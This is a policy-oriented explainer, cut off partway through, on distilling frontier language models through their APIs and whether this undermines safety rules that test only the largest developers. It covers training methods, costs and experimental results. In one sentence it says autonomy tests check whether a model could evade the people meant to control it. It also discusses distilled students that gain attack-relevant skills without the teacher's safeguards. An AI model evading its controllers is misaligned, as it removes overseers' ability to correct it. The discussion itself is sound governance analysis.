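# Can smaller AI developers distill the capabilities of frontier models, and does that undermine the case for testing only the largest labs?

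## What is distillation, and why do safety rules single out the largest developers?

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). AI companies routinely distill their own models, mostly to get smaller versions that are cheaper to run. A company can also distill a model it does not own. To gather the training material, it needs little more than a long list of questions and access to the other company's API, the interface through which software sends queries to a model and receives its answers.

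Distillation matters for safety policy because the rules that require safety tests of advanced AI models apply mainly to developers who train at the largest scale. A company may be too small to fall under those rules, or be based in a country where they don't apply. If it can still acquire much of the best models' capability by querying them, the tests may miss models that matter for safety.

Governments already treat distillation as a security problem. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, called distillation the core of these firms' development strategy. But two people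 familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

### How a language model is built, and where a teacher can help

A language model uses a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token in a stretch of text. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the think tank CNAS divides training, the process of setting those numbers, into two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, including much of the public internet. This gives it broad knowledge, but it is not yet good at following instructions.

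Post-training refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate high-quality solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts difficult problems itself and receives a reward when it succeeds, which strengthens the strategies that worked. SFT also makes RL more productive, because a model that has already imitated good solutions can solve more of the problems used in RL and so has more successes to learn from.

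A developer can use a teacher's outputs at nearly every point in training. The most direct use is to have the teacher write training examples. In 2024, according to The Straits Times, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A developer may also want the teacher's reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Many American developers hide these traces for that reason.

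A strong model can also clean a training set, removing duplicates, junk and subtle errors of reasoning, and grade the student's attempts during RL. CNAS points out that checking 1 + 2 = 3 doesn't require a capable model, but judging whether a whole program still works after being translated into another programming language requires a very capable one. There is some sign that developers use teachers this way. The agencies' advisory, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), describes Moonshot AI using American models to improve both SFT and RL for its Kimi models.

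Reinforcement learning (RL) limits how much distillation can save. The newsletter Interconnects argues in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the student model has to learn from its own attempts, and that generating them is most of the computing cost. A teacher model can supply the problems and mark the answers, but the student's developer still has to pay to generate the attempts.

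### Two meanings of distillation

"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), written at Google, addressed the problem that the most accurate systems were too slow and expensive to serve to large numbers of users. It proposed training a small model to match a large model's probabilities instead of only its final answers. For example, an image classifier that sees a BMW may give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" but a far smaller one to "carrot". These probabilities show which things the large model treats as similar, so a small model trained to reproduce them learns more from each example than it would from the label alone.

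The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It did badly on threes at first, but after they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of them. It had learned about threes from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits.

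Someone querying a closed model, which is reachable only through interfaces its developer controls, cannot use the 2015 method because the API does not expose the information it requires. Distillation now usually means collecting the teacher's text and training the student to predict it. Interconnects prefers the term "synthetic data" and considers this perhaps the most useful everyday method AI researchers have for improving models. Below, "distillation" has this broad sense, which also includes using a teacher for data cleaning or grading.

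Companies still use the older method internally, where they have full access to the teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a recipe that several developers have adopted. They train separate specialist models with RL, such as one for mathematics and another for code, and then combine their skills in a single student. The student writes and the specialists score every token, which gives much more detailed feedback than RL's single reward for a whole attempt. NVIDIA used more than ten specialist teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra. Alibaba's Qwen team used a similar method with a large teacher and small students, and reported better results than RL in roughly a tenth of the computing time. An outsider who gets only text from a closed model cannot copy this recipe in full, so results from in-house distillation are a poor guide to what a rival could gain through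 an API.

Distilling one's own model also differs from distilling a competitor's in whether the developer has permission. In its brief *Adversarial Distillation*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls distillation authorised when it happens within a company or under a permissive open-source licence, and adversarial when the actor has covert or indirect access and, often, breaks the teacher model's terms of use. CNAS uses "adversarial" more narrowly, for unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. Distillation itself is not illegal, The Straits Times notes, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to train competing systems.

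A student model that can help with a cyberattack is equally dangerous whether or not its developer broke a contract to train it. The distinction between permitted and unpermitted distillation also blurs over time. Once one developer has distilled a closed model and released the student as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, other developers can freely distill from that student, using its output probabilities as well as its text.

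### What safety tests look for, and what triggers them

People who test a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, want to know what it can do and whether its safeguards prevent misuse. They worry most about its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and autonomous work. A common cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. Scores can rise quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In biology and chemistry, testers look for practical help towards a weapon, such as advice that gets a person with little training past a laboratory step that would otherwise stop them. Tests of autonomy measure how far a model can carry a long task, including AI research,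 without supervision, and whether it could evade the people meant to control it.

Safety rules use thresholds to decide which developers have which duties. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A revenue threshold applies to the company instead of the model, and places further duties on developers whose yearly revenue exceeds a set sum.

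A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards when testing shows a model has reached it. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level for cybersecurity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, this level covers models that could help with complex intrusions or with developing zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software maker does not yet know about.

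A distilled model could fall below the compute and revenue thresholds but still have abilities that would put it over a capability threshold. However, someone has to test the model to find that out, and many schemes use compute or revenue to determine who must run the test.

### Why the rules start with the largest developers

The case for starting with the largest developers is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, set it out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, so new dangerous abilities should appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Testing is expensive, and a high threshold spares start-ups and university groups because larger training runs require more money. Heim and Koessler estimated the computing cost of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run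 at about $7 million and of a 10<sup>26</sup> run at about $70 million. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, whereas dangerous abilities can be measured only once there is a model to test.

Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and accepted that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous. They wanted compute thresholds to act as a first filter, followed by capability tests.

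One of their arguments is more vulnerable to distillation than the rest. They held that compute thresholds are hard to dodge because a developer who uses the same methods with less compute ends up with a weaker model. But a student model gets part of its ability from the compute another developer used to train its teacher. They put fine-tuning compute at usually around 1% of pre-training compute, yet cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Those estimates cover many techniques besides distillation, and the 1% figure predates the heavy use of RL. Still, they make it plausible that a model's compute total could badly understate what it can do.

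### The objection in four steps

The argument that distillation undermines size-based testing runs as follows:

1. A smaller developer can obtain much of a frontier model's capability from its outputs.
2. This includes the dangerous capabilities.
3. The resulting model falls outside the rules.
4. Testing the largest developers therefore gives little protection against it.

The Straits Times reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. According to the Frontier Model Forum, how closely a distilled model matches the original depends partly on how many outputs the developer can collect and how much compute it has for training. The size of the gap matters because a distilled model that is two years behind the original poses a different problem from one that is three months behind.

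The claim about dangerous capabilities needs its own evidence. A provider can refuse dangerous requests, so the teacher's most dangerous knowledge may never appear in the text used to train the student. OpenAI worries about a less direct route. A student trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may learn skills that also help an attacker, and it may not inherit the safeguards that would have made the teacher refuse. OpenAI has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, which is a reason to seek outside evidence but not to dismiss the mechanism. The student that recognised threes without seeing any is a weak precedent, because it learned from probabilities that a closed model's API does not provide.

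The word "smaller" can also mislead. Alibaba, one of the six companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI named, is large by almost any measure. A model may fall outside a rule because its training used too little compute, because its developer earns too little, or because its developer is under another government's jurisdiction. Lowering the compute or revenue threshold would not help in the third case.

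Finally, distillation is a stronger objection to testing only the largest developers than to testing them first. Testing only the largest is sufficient if nobody else's model is dangerous enough to need a test, and one sufficiently capable student model would disprove that. Testing the largest first depends on the weaker assumption that new dangerous abilities usually appear at the largest developers before they appear elsewhere. Distillation fits that assumption fairly well, though not perfectly, because a student needs a teacher. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. But if the order mostly holds, a dangerous result at a large developer is also a warning about the models that others will train on its outputs, provided that somebody tests those too.

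## How does one model learn from another's answers, and what limits it?

A developer who distills a closed model through its API usually chooses prompts, collects the model's answers, discards the bad ones, fine-tunes their own model on the rest, and then continues training it with reinforcement learning.

The prompts determine what the student can learn. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that supervised fine-tuning datasets have contained about a million prompts, and that finding good ones is now often the hardest part. To teach a student research-level physics, for example, a developer needs problems hard enough that the teacher has to use research-level physics to answer them.

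The teacher then answers each prompt, preferably with its full reasoning. Some answers are wrong, so developers filter them. In maths they can check each final answer against a known solution, and in programming they can run the code. A research plan has no answer key, so a person or another model has to judge it.

During fine-tuning, the student receives a prompt and the first part of the teacher's answer, and predicts the next token. The training software adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's token more probable, and repeats this for every token of every answer. Lambert calls this stage "the start of a long, strenuous process", in which developers generate and filter more examples and then run extensive RL. He expects distillation to contribute less to the final model as RL takes up more of the training. He has built open models, but he offers no measurement to support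 this judgement.

### The two training objectives

Fine-tuning on text is the second of two ways to copy a teacher. The first is the 2015 method, which needs the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens have more influence on training. The student learns by minimising −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log q<sub>i</sub>, where p is the teacher's probability for each token and q is the student's, both at the same raised temperature. Hinton and colleagues used a temperature of 20 in their main test on handwritten digits and set the student's temperature back to 1 after training.

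The second objective needs only the teacher's text. Training minimises −Σ log q(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub><t</sub>), where x is the prompt, y<sub>t</sub> is the teacher's token at position t, and y<sub><t</sub> is the teacher's preceding tokens. This maximises the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer.

A vocabulary of three words shows the difference. Suppose the sentence so far is "She sat down on the", and the teacher happens to write "sofa". Two students give that word the same probability but disagree about the other two:

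| | sofa | couch | volcano | Loss from the text alone | Loss from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | 29% | 1% | | |
| Student A | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Student B | 70% | 1% | 29% | 0.36 | 1.60 |

The loss measures how wrong the student is, so lower is better. These figures use natural logarithms and a temperature of 1. Student B is much worse, but you can see this only from the probabilities, because the text contains only the word "sofa". Raising the temperature to 2 would change the teacher's probabilities to about 57%, 36% and 7%, giving "volcano" more weight in the comparison.

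A developer could recover the missing information by asking the same question repeatedly. In a hundred attempts, the teacher would write "couch" about 29 times and "volcano" about once. *On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells access to training tools, notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities. But estimating the probabilities of rare alternatives takes a great many samples. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. In ordinary distillation, most stretches of text occur only once, so the student gets one draw from the teacher's probabilities at each point.

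Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it. *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the teacher's text as the standard method for proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Even when the teacher is open-weight and its probabilities are available, the student can't always use them directly. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that different model families divide text into different tokens, so a teacher's list of probabilities may not line up with the student's.

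Hidden reasoning traces are a more serious obstacle. If a teacher model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning but the API returns only a 300-token solution, the student model can't learn from the false starts and corrections that led to it. Lambert thinks developers get around this by making the API reveal the reasoning, and that the data would otherwise be very hard to train on.

### Learning from someone else's good moves

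Even complete traces show only what the teacher did in situations that its own earlier actions led to. The student will make different mistakes and end up in situations that the data never covered.

Researchers call training on another model's outputs off-policy learning. In on-policy learning, the student model trains on its own attempts, as in RL. Thinking Machines compares off-policy learning to studying a chess grandmaster's games, where the moves are excellent but come from positions a beginner rarely reaches.

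The mismatch matters more as answers get longer. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) explains that each token depends on the ones before it, so an early error can lead to more errors. Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers. It would finish a 1,000-token answer without an error about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer less than 0.01% of the time. Real models recover from some errors, so these figures exaggerate the problem. But compounding errors may still make imitation work better for short explanations than for the long autonomous tasks that safety testers worry about.

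Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch, but the student gets only one result per attempt, like a chess player who learns that they lost but not which move caused the loss.

### The teacher as a grader

If the developer can read the teacher's probabilities, the teacher can supply the missing detail by grading every token the student writes. The penalty for each token is the logarithm of the student's probability for it minus the logarithm of the teacher's. If Student B writes "volcano", the penalty is log(0.29) − log(0.01), or about 3.4. If it writes "sofa", the penalty is zero, because both models give that word the same probability.

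Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A small Qwen model treated it as an arithmetic problem and didn't account for the ice melting. The larger teacher model mainly penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

Agarwal and colleagues found that this kind of training improved small students' summarisation, translation and arithmetic roughly twice as much as the usual distillation methods did. Their largest student had 800 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Thinking Machines later tried it on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 400,000 teacher-written examples. Raising the model's score on a maths competition from 60% to 70% took about 77,000 further prompts with token-by-token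 grading. The company estimated by extrapolation, without running the training, that the same gain from more imitation would have required about 2 million examples in total and 9 to 30 times as much additional compute.

These results required a teacher whose probabilities the developer could read. In-house training with several specialist teachers also requires this access. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), such training produced a student that equals or beats the best of its teachers in most subjects. An outsider who cannot read the teacher's probabilities needs a substitute for them.

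A student model can also learn from a second model trained to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) rewarded the student when the second model rated its answers as similar to the teacher's. As the student improved, the second model had to detect subtler differences. A student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to GPT-5-Chat on one evaluation of chat answers, graded by GPT-4o. However, a model can write pleasing chat answers without matching its teacher on hard problems. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a related approach that uses rubrics and the teacher's answers to judge the student's current attempts.

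The developer can also have the closed model grade the student's answers directly, but the cost grows with the number and length of the attempts. If a student makes 16 10,000-token attempts at each of 100,000 problems, the grader has to read 16 billion tokens. Lambert argues that such grading is messy and that Chinese developers could not afford to use the strongest models for it throughout RL. Cheaper models can do only the easier grading.

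### When the teacher is too strong

A better teacher model does not always produce a better student, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. The student may be unable to follow reasoning too far beyond its own ability.

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned student models of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. They compared training on long and short reasoning traces and, separately, training on solutions from teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table gives each Qwen student's average score on five maths benchmarks after training.

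| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students did better with short traces and the small teacher, while every student with 7 billion parameters or more did better with long traces and the large teacher. Small students that already specialised in maths had less trouble, so knowledge of the subject seems to matter as well as size.

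Li and colleagues had compared the students in this experiment only after distillation. In April 2026, Kajitsuka and colleagues used the same data and code but also tested the students beforehand. They found that distillation had made most of the students worse, so the original comparison had mostly measured which training did less damage.

They also objected that Li and colleagues had kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This filter isolates the effect of the teacher's reasoning style, but it also removes a strong teacher's main practical advantage, which is that it can solve more problems and so provide more examples.

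Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore ran new tests on 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers were far ahead of the students, and let each teacher contribute all its correct answers. Distillation now helped on most tasks. Among the tasks where it reliably worked, the capacity gap still appeared in 8 of 11 when they compared large and small teachers, but in only 2 of 10 when they compared long and short traces. When one teacher performed much better than the other, its students were at least as good as the other's. The researchers trained each student only once and had about 100 test questions per task, so the results for single tasks are shaky.

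The capacity gap is real, but it is only a limited obstacle for the developers that concern regulators. It most affects models small enough to run on a phone. A company trying to approach the frontier would use a much larger student, and both studies give it reason to prefer a clearly stronger teacher. But neither study used a teacher as far ahead as today's best closed models. Lambert reports that developers of fully open reasoning models have had trouble switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best as a teacher.

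### How a student can get worse

The damage that Kajitsuka and colleagues found is a separate limit. Their explanation is that modern student models already reason well, and that fine-tuning them on solutions from another source can override what they know.

In 2026, another group of researchers looked for the cause by fine-tuning several student models on other models' replies to everyday chat requests, which were largely unrelated to the later tests. The students mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at maths problems that require long reasoning.

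The researchers tested four explanations. One was that the students were imitating less capable teachers, but Qwen students also got worse after training on the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Another was that the teacher's text was too unlike anything the student would write. The evidence for this was weak because lists of numbers from a teacher were even harder for the student to predict but did much less harm.

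A third possibility was that the training had damaged the student's parameters generally. To check, the researchers labelled one part of the training data "mode A" and the other "mode B". The student later lost ability in mode B but kept it in mode A, so the underlying skill had survived.

They tentatively concluded that the student had adopted the teacher's style of reasoning without being good at it. A Qwen model that normally sets out its maths in a structured format stopped doing so after learning from a Llama model. A small amount of training on the student's own earlier chat replies usually restored most of its ability, even though those replies weren't about maths. RL restored it less reliably.

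This limit therefore mostly affects developers who fine-tune carelessly. Those who test the student before and after training will notice the loss and can often repair it with little effort. The limit is also one reason that having many stolen answers is poor evidence of a large gain in ability. Interconnects notes that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student unexpectedly worse.

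### When distillation beats ordinary training

All these limits concern how well a student learns from a given teacher. A developer also has to decide whether to use a teacher at all, when the same compute could go into ordinary training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied that choice at Apple with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. They used the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training and measured how well each student predicted unseen text. Their formula has this form:

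L<sub>S</sub> = L<sub>T</sub> + g × (A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>)<sup>γ</sup>

L<sub>S</sub> is the student's prediction loss, L<sub>T</sub> is the teacher's, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor g depends on how the teacher compares with what the student could have achieved by ordinary training. A better teacher lowers L<sub>T</sub> but can raise g, and past a certain point improving the teacher makes the student worse. In this account, the capacity gap depends on the difference in learning ability between the two models, and size is only one part of that difference.

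Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation saves compute only if the student's training stays below a certain amount, which grows with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. With enough data and compute, ordinary training always matches distillation. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, it would do better to train the student directly.

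Distilling through an API is attractive because it meets the second condition, since somebody else has already paid to train the teacher. The precise numbers do not apply here, because an API returns text instead of probabilities and developers mostly use that text after pre-training.

### What it costs

Buying the answers can be cheap. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, four billion tokens would cost $80,000, and 100 billion would cost $2 million. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so four billion tokens would be about 160,000 to 400,000 exchanges. The SFT dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens, and buying that many would cost $400,000 at the same price.

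Training on the answers takes little compute. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token. For a student with 32 billion parameters and four billion tokens, one pass through the data takes

6 × (32 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is about 13,000 times higher. Even with 100 billion tokens, the total would be about a five-hundredth of the threshold. Thinking Machines' figures are similar. Training its 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 examples took 3.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and generating those examples with the teacher took more than twice as much, 8.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>. When a developer buys answers through an API, the provider's computers do that work, so a count of the student's own training compute leaves it out.

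The example also leaves out the cost of pre-training the student's base model, which is most of the cost of a capable model. Pre-training a model with 32 billion parameters on, say, 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 2,500 times as much as the fine-tuning. At the rate that Heim and Koessler estimated, that would cost about $1.3 million. A developer can avoid this cost by starting from an open-weight model, and would remain below the EU threshold either way.

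If only one in four answers is good enough to keep, four billion usable tokens cost $320,000 instead of $80,000. The developer also has to pay for collecting prompts and for training runs that fail.

The compute needed for RL is harder to estimate because it varies so much. According to figures from Alibaba's Qwen3 report, reproduced by Thinking Machines, RL took 17,920 GPU-hours, or about two years on a single chip, to raise a small model's score on one maths competition from 55% to 67.6%. A developer trying to match a frontier model needs comparable improvements in coding, science and long autonomous tasks, and must train a larger student model that uses more compute for each attempt.

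## How much do student models gain in controlled experiments?

Researchers can measure what distillation adds by testing a student model before and after training, or by comparing it with a model that started from the same parameters but had a different teacher or none. The results range from slightly lower scores than the original model's to scores many times higher.

### Imitating ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested the belief, held by many developers that year, that inexpensive imitations had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. The makers of one open model, Vicuna, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The researchers trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's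 without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better.

However, the students scored no better than before on three benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), Natural Questions (factual questions that Wikipedia can answer) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), and more imitation data didn't help. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also wrote a list 13% of the time, while the student with the most training did so 81% of the time. Crowd workers without expert knowledge tended to miss the factual errors in the students' confident, well-organised answers.

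Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions test. The model with 13 billion parameters scored 20 on that test before any imitation training, 15 after training on general conversations, and 27 after training on the targeted questions. ChatGPT scored 31. Starting from a larger model helped more than adding imitation data, so the researchers advised open developers to build better base models instead of copying closed ones.

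### Learning from reasoning traces

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that displayed its full reasoning. DeepSeek had trained the model to reason mostly through RL. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), RL alone raised an early version's score on AIME, a US maths competition for strong high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens, without RL. The results below come from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. MATH consists of competition math problems, and GPQA contains hard multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry.

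| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its largest student needs about as much computation per token despite being about a twentieth of the size.

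*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested that student alongside the version of the same Qwen model that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. The R1 student scored 70.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.7% for Alibaba's version.

Epoch AI says these students learned from R1's output probabilities, but *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes the training as ordinary fine-tuning on R1's text. If *OpenThoughts* is right, the method needs only the teacher's visible reasoning and answers.

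### How many examples a student needs

Students sometimes gain a lot from very little data. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 answer each one once. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on all the answers, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. They compared this student with three models that other groups had trained from the same base using RL alone, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems. HMMT is another high-school maths competition.

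| Test | Base model | Student after 920 examples | Best of the three RL-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 61.2% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9% | 34.6% | 20.9% |
| GPQA | 34.9% | 60.0% | 57.7% |
| MATH | 70.1% | 93.8% | 90.7% |

The student's answers to AIME problems averaged about 14,000 tokens. If R1's were about as long, the training set had around 13 million tokens, which would cost about $260 at $20 per million. The largest ChatGPT imitation used more than ten times as much data, so a shortage of data can't be the main reason the 2023 students failed to improve.

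A more likely explanation is that this student could already do much of the maths, but unreliably. Given eight attempts at each problem, the base model solved about 47% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once. After training, its answers were 12 times longer and full of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which the base model rarely wrote. When Hu and colleagues blocked those words, the trained model's scores fell but stayed comparable. They concluded that the student had learned to question its approach and try others, rather than just copying R1's vocabulary.

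*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the published version, reports using fewer than 920 examples and describes the work as a controlled case study. The gain also looks somewhat larger than it was because the student started as a base model, and almost any competent fine-tuning helps a base model follow a test's instructions. Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the same model scored 44.6% on GPQA in tests by Ettinger and colleagues, compared with 34.9% for the base model in this study.

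Smaller students seem to need far more data. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose training examples for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Their final dataset had 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in maths, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The teacher, Alibaba's open reasoning model QwQ-32B, answered each question up to 16 times. Fine-tuning on this data raised the student's average across 12 tests from 24.0 to 55.3. The researchers had set aside four of the tests while designing the dataset, to avoid tuning it to them. On one of these, the 2025 AIME, the student's score rose from 8.0% to 53.3%.

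Students trained on the best source of coding questions averaged 17 points higher than those trained on the worst. Discarding answers that looked wrong brought no significant benefit, which fits with Hu and colleagues' success using unfiltered answers. R1 solved more problems than QwQ but was the worse teacher, another case of the capacity gap or something like it.

Guha and colleagues reported that their student beat DeepSeek's R1 student of the same size by 12.4 points on average. Ettinger and colleagues later tested both models. Guha's model still led in maths, scoring 57.2% against 40.2% on the 2025 AIME. On GPQA, it had led 53.7% to 33.2% in the original tests but trailed 47.6% to 54.4% in the retest. Test settings can evidently change a result by 20 points, so comparisons between scores from different research groups need care.

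### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Commercial developers continue training their models after imitation. Olmo 3 is the closest public equivalent to a full commercial pipeline, because the non-profit Allen Institute for AI pre-trained the model itself and published the data and scores at each stage. The institute fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter base model on about 2.25 million examples, with reasoning traces mainly from QwQ-32B and R1. It then trained the model to prefer the better of two answers, and finally used RL. A later version, Olmo 3.1, had about three times as much RL.

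| Test | After imitation | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.2 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.7 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.4 | 86.4 |

Imitation alone produced a strong maths score, but the later stages added another 12 points and nearly doubled the score on following precise instructions. Scores were still rising when the developers ran out of compute. This supports Lambert's view that imitation gives a model a good start but much of the improvement has to come from RL. Neither imitation nor the later stages raised scores on the knowledge tests much.

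The table can't show exactly how much the teachers contributed, because Ettinger and colleagues had already included reasoning traces in the last part of pre-training and had no 32-billion-parameter model trained without teacher data for comparison.

A developer who has good teachers but no base model still has to pre-train a base model. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, including about 47 days of pre-training, and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

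### When the teacher hides its reasoning

All these students learned from full reasoning traces, which many closed providers now hide. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to train students on a teacher's actions alone. They used tasks that require software tools, such as looking up a customer's order or planning a trip. Their teacher was DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, whose reasoning is visible, so they could compare students trained with and without that reasoning.

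They collected 15,885 successful runs on 500 shop tasks and 1,986 on 45 travel tasks, and turned the teacher's actions into hints. A hint might list every tool the teacher called and what it entered, or only the names of the tools. During training, a single model attempts the task with a hint and also learns to manage without one. For the attempts with a hint, training maximises

E[R] − β × D<sub>KL</sub>(π(· | task, hint) ‖ π(· | task))

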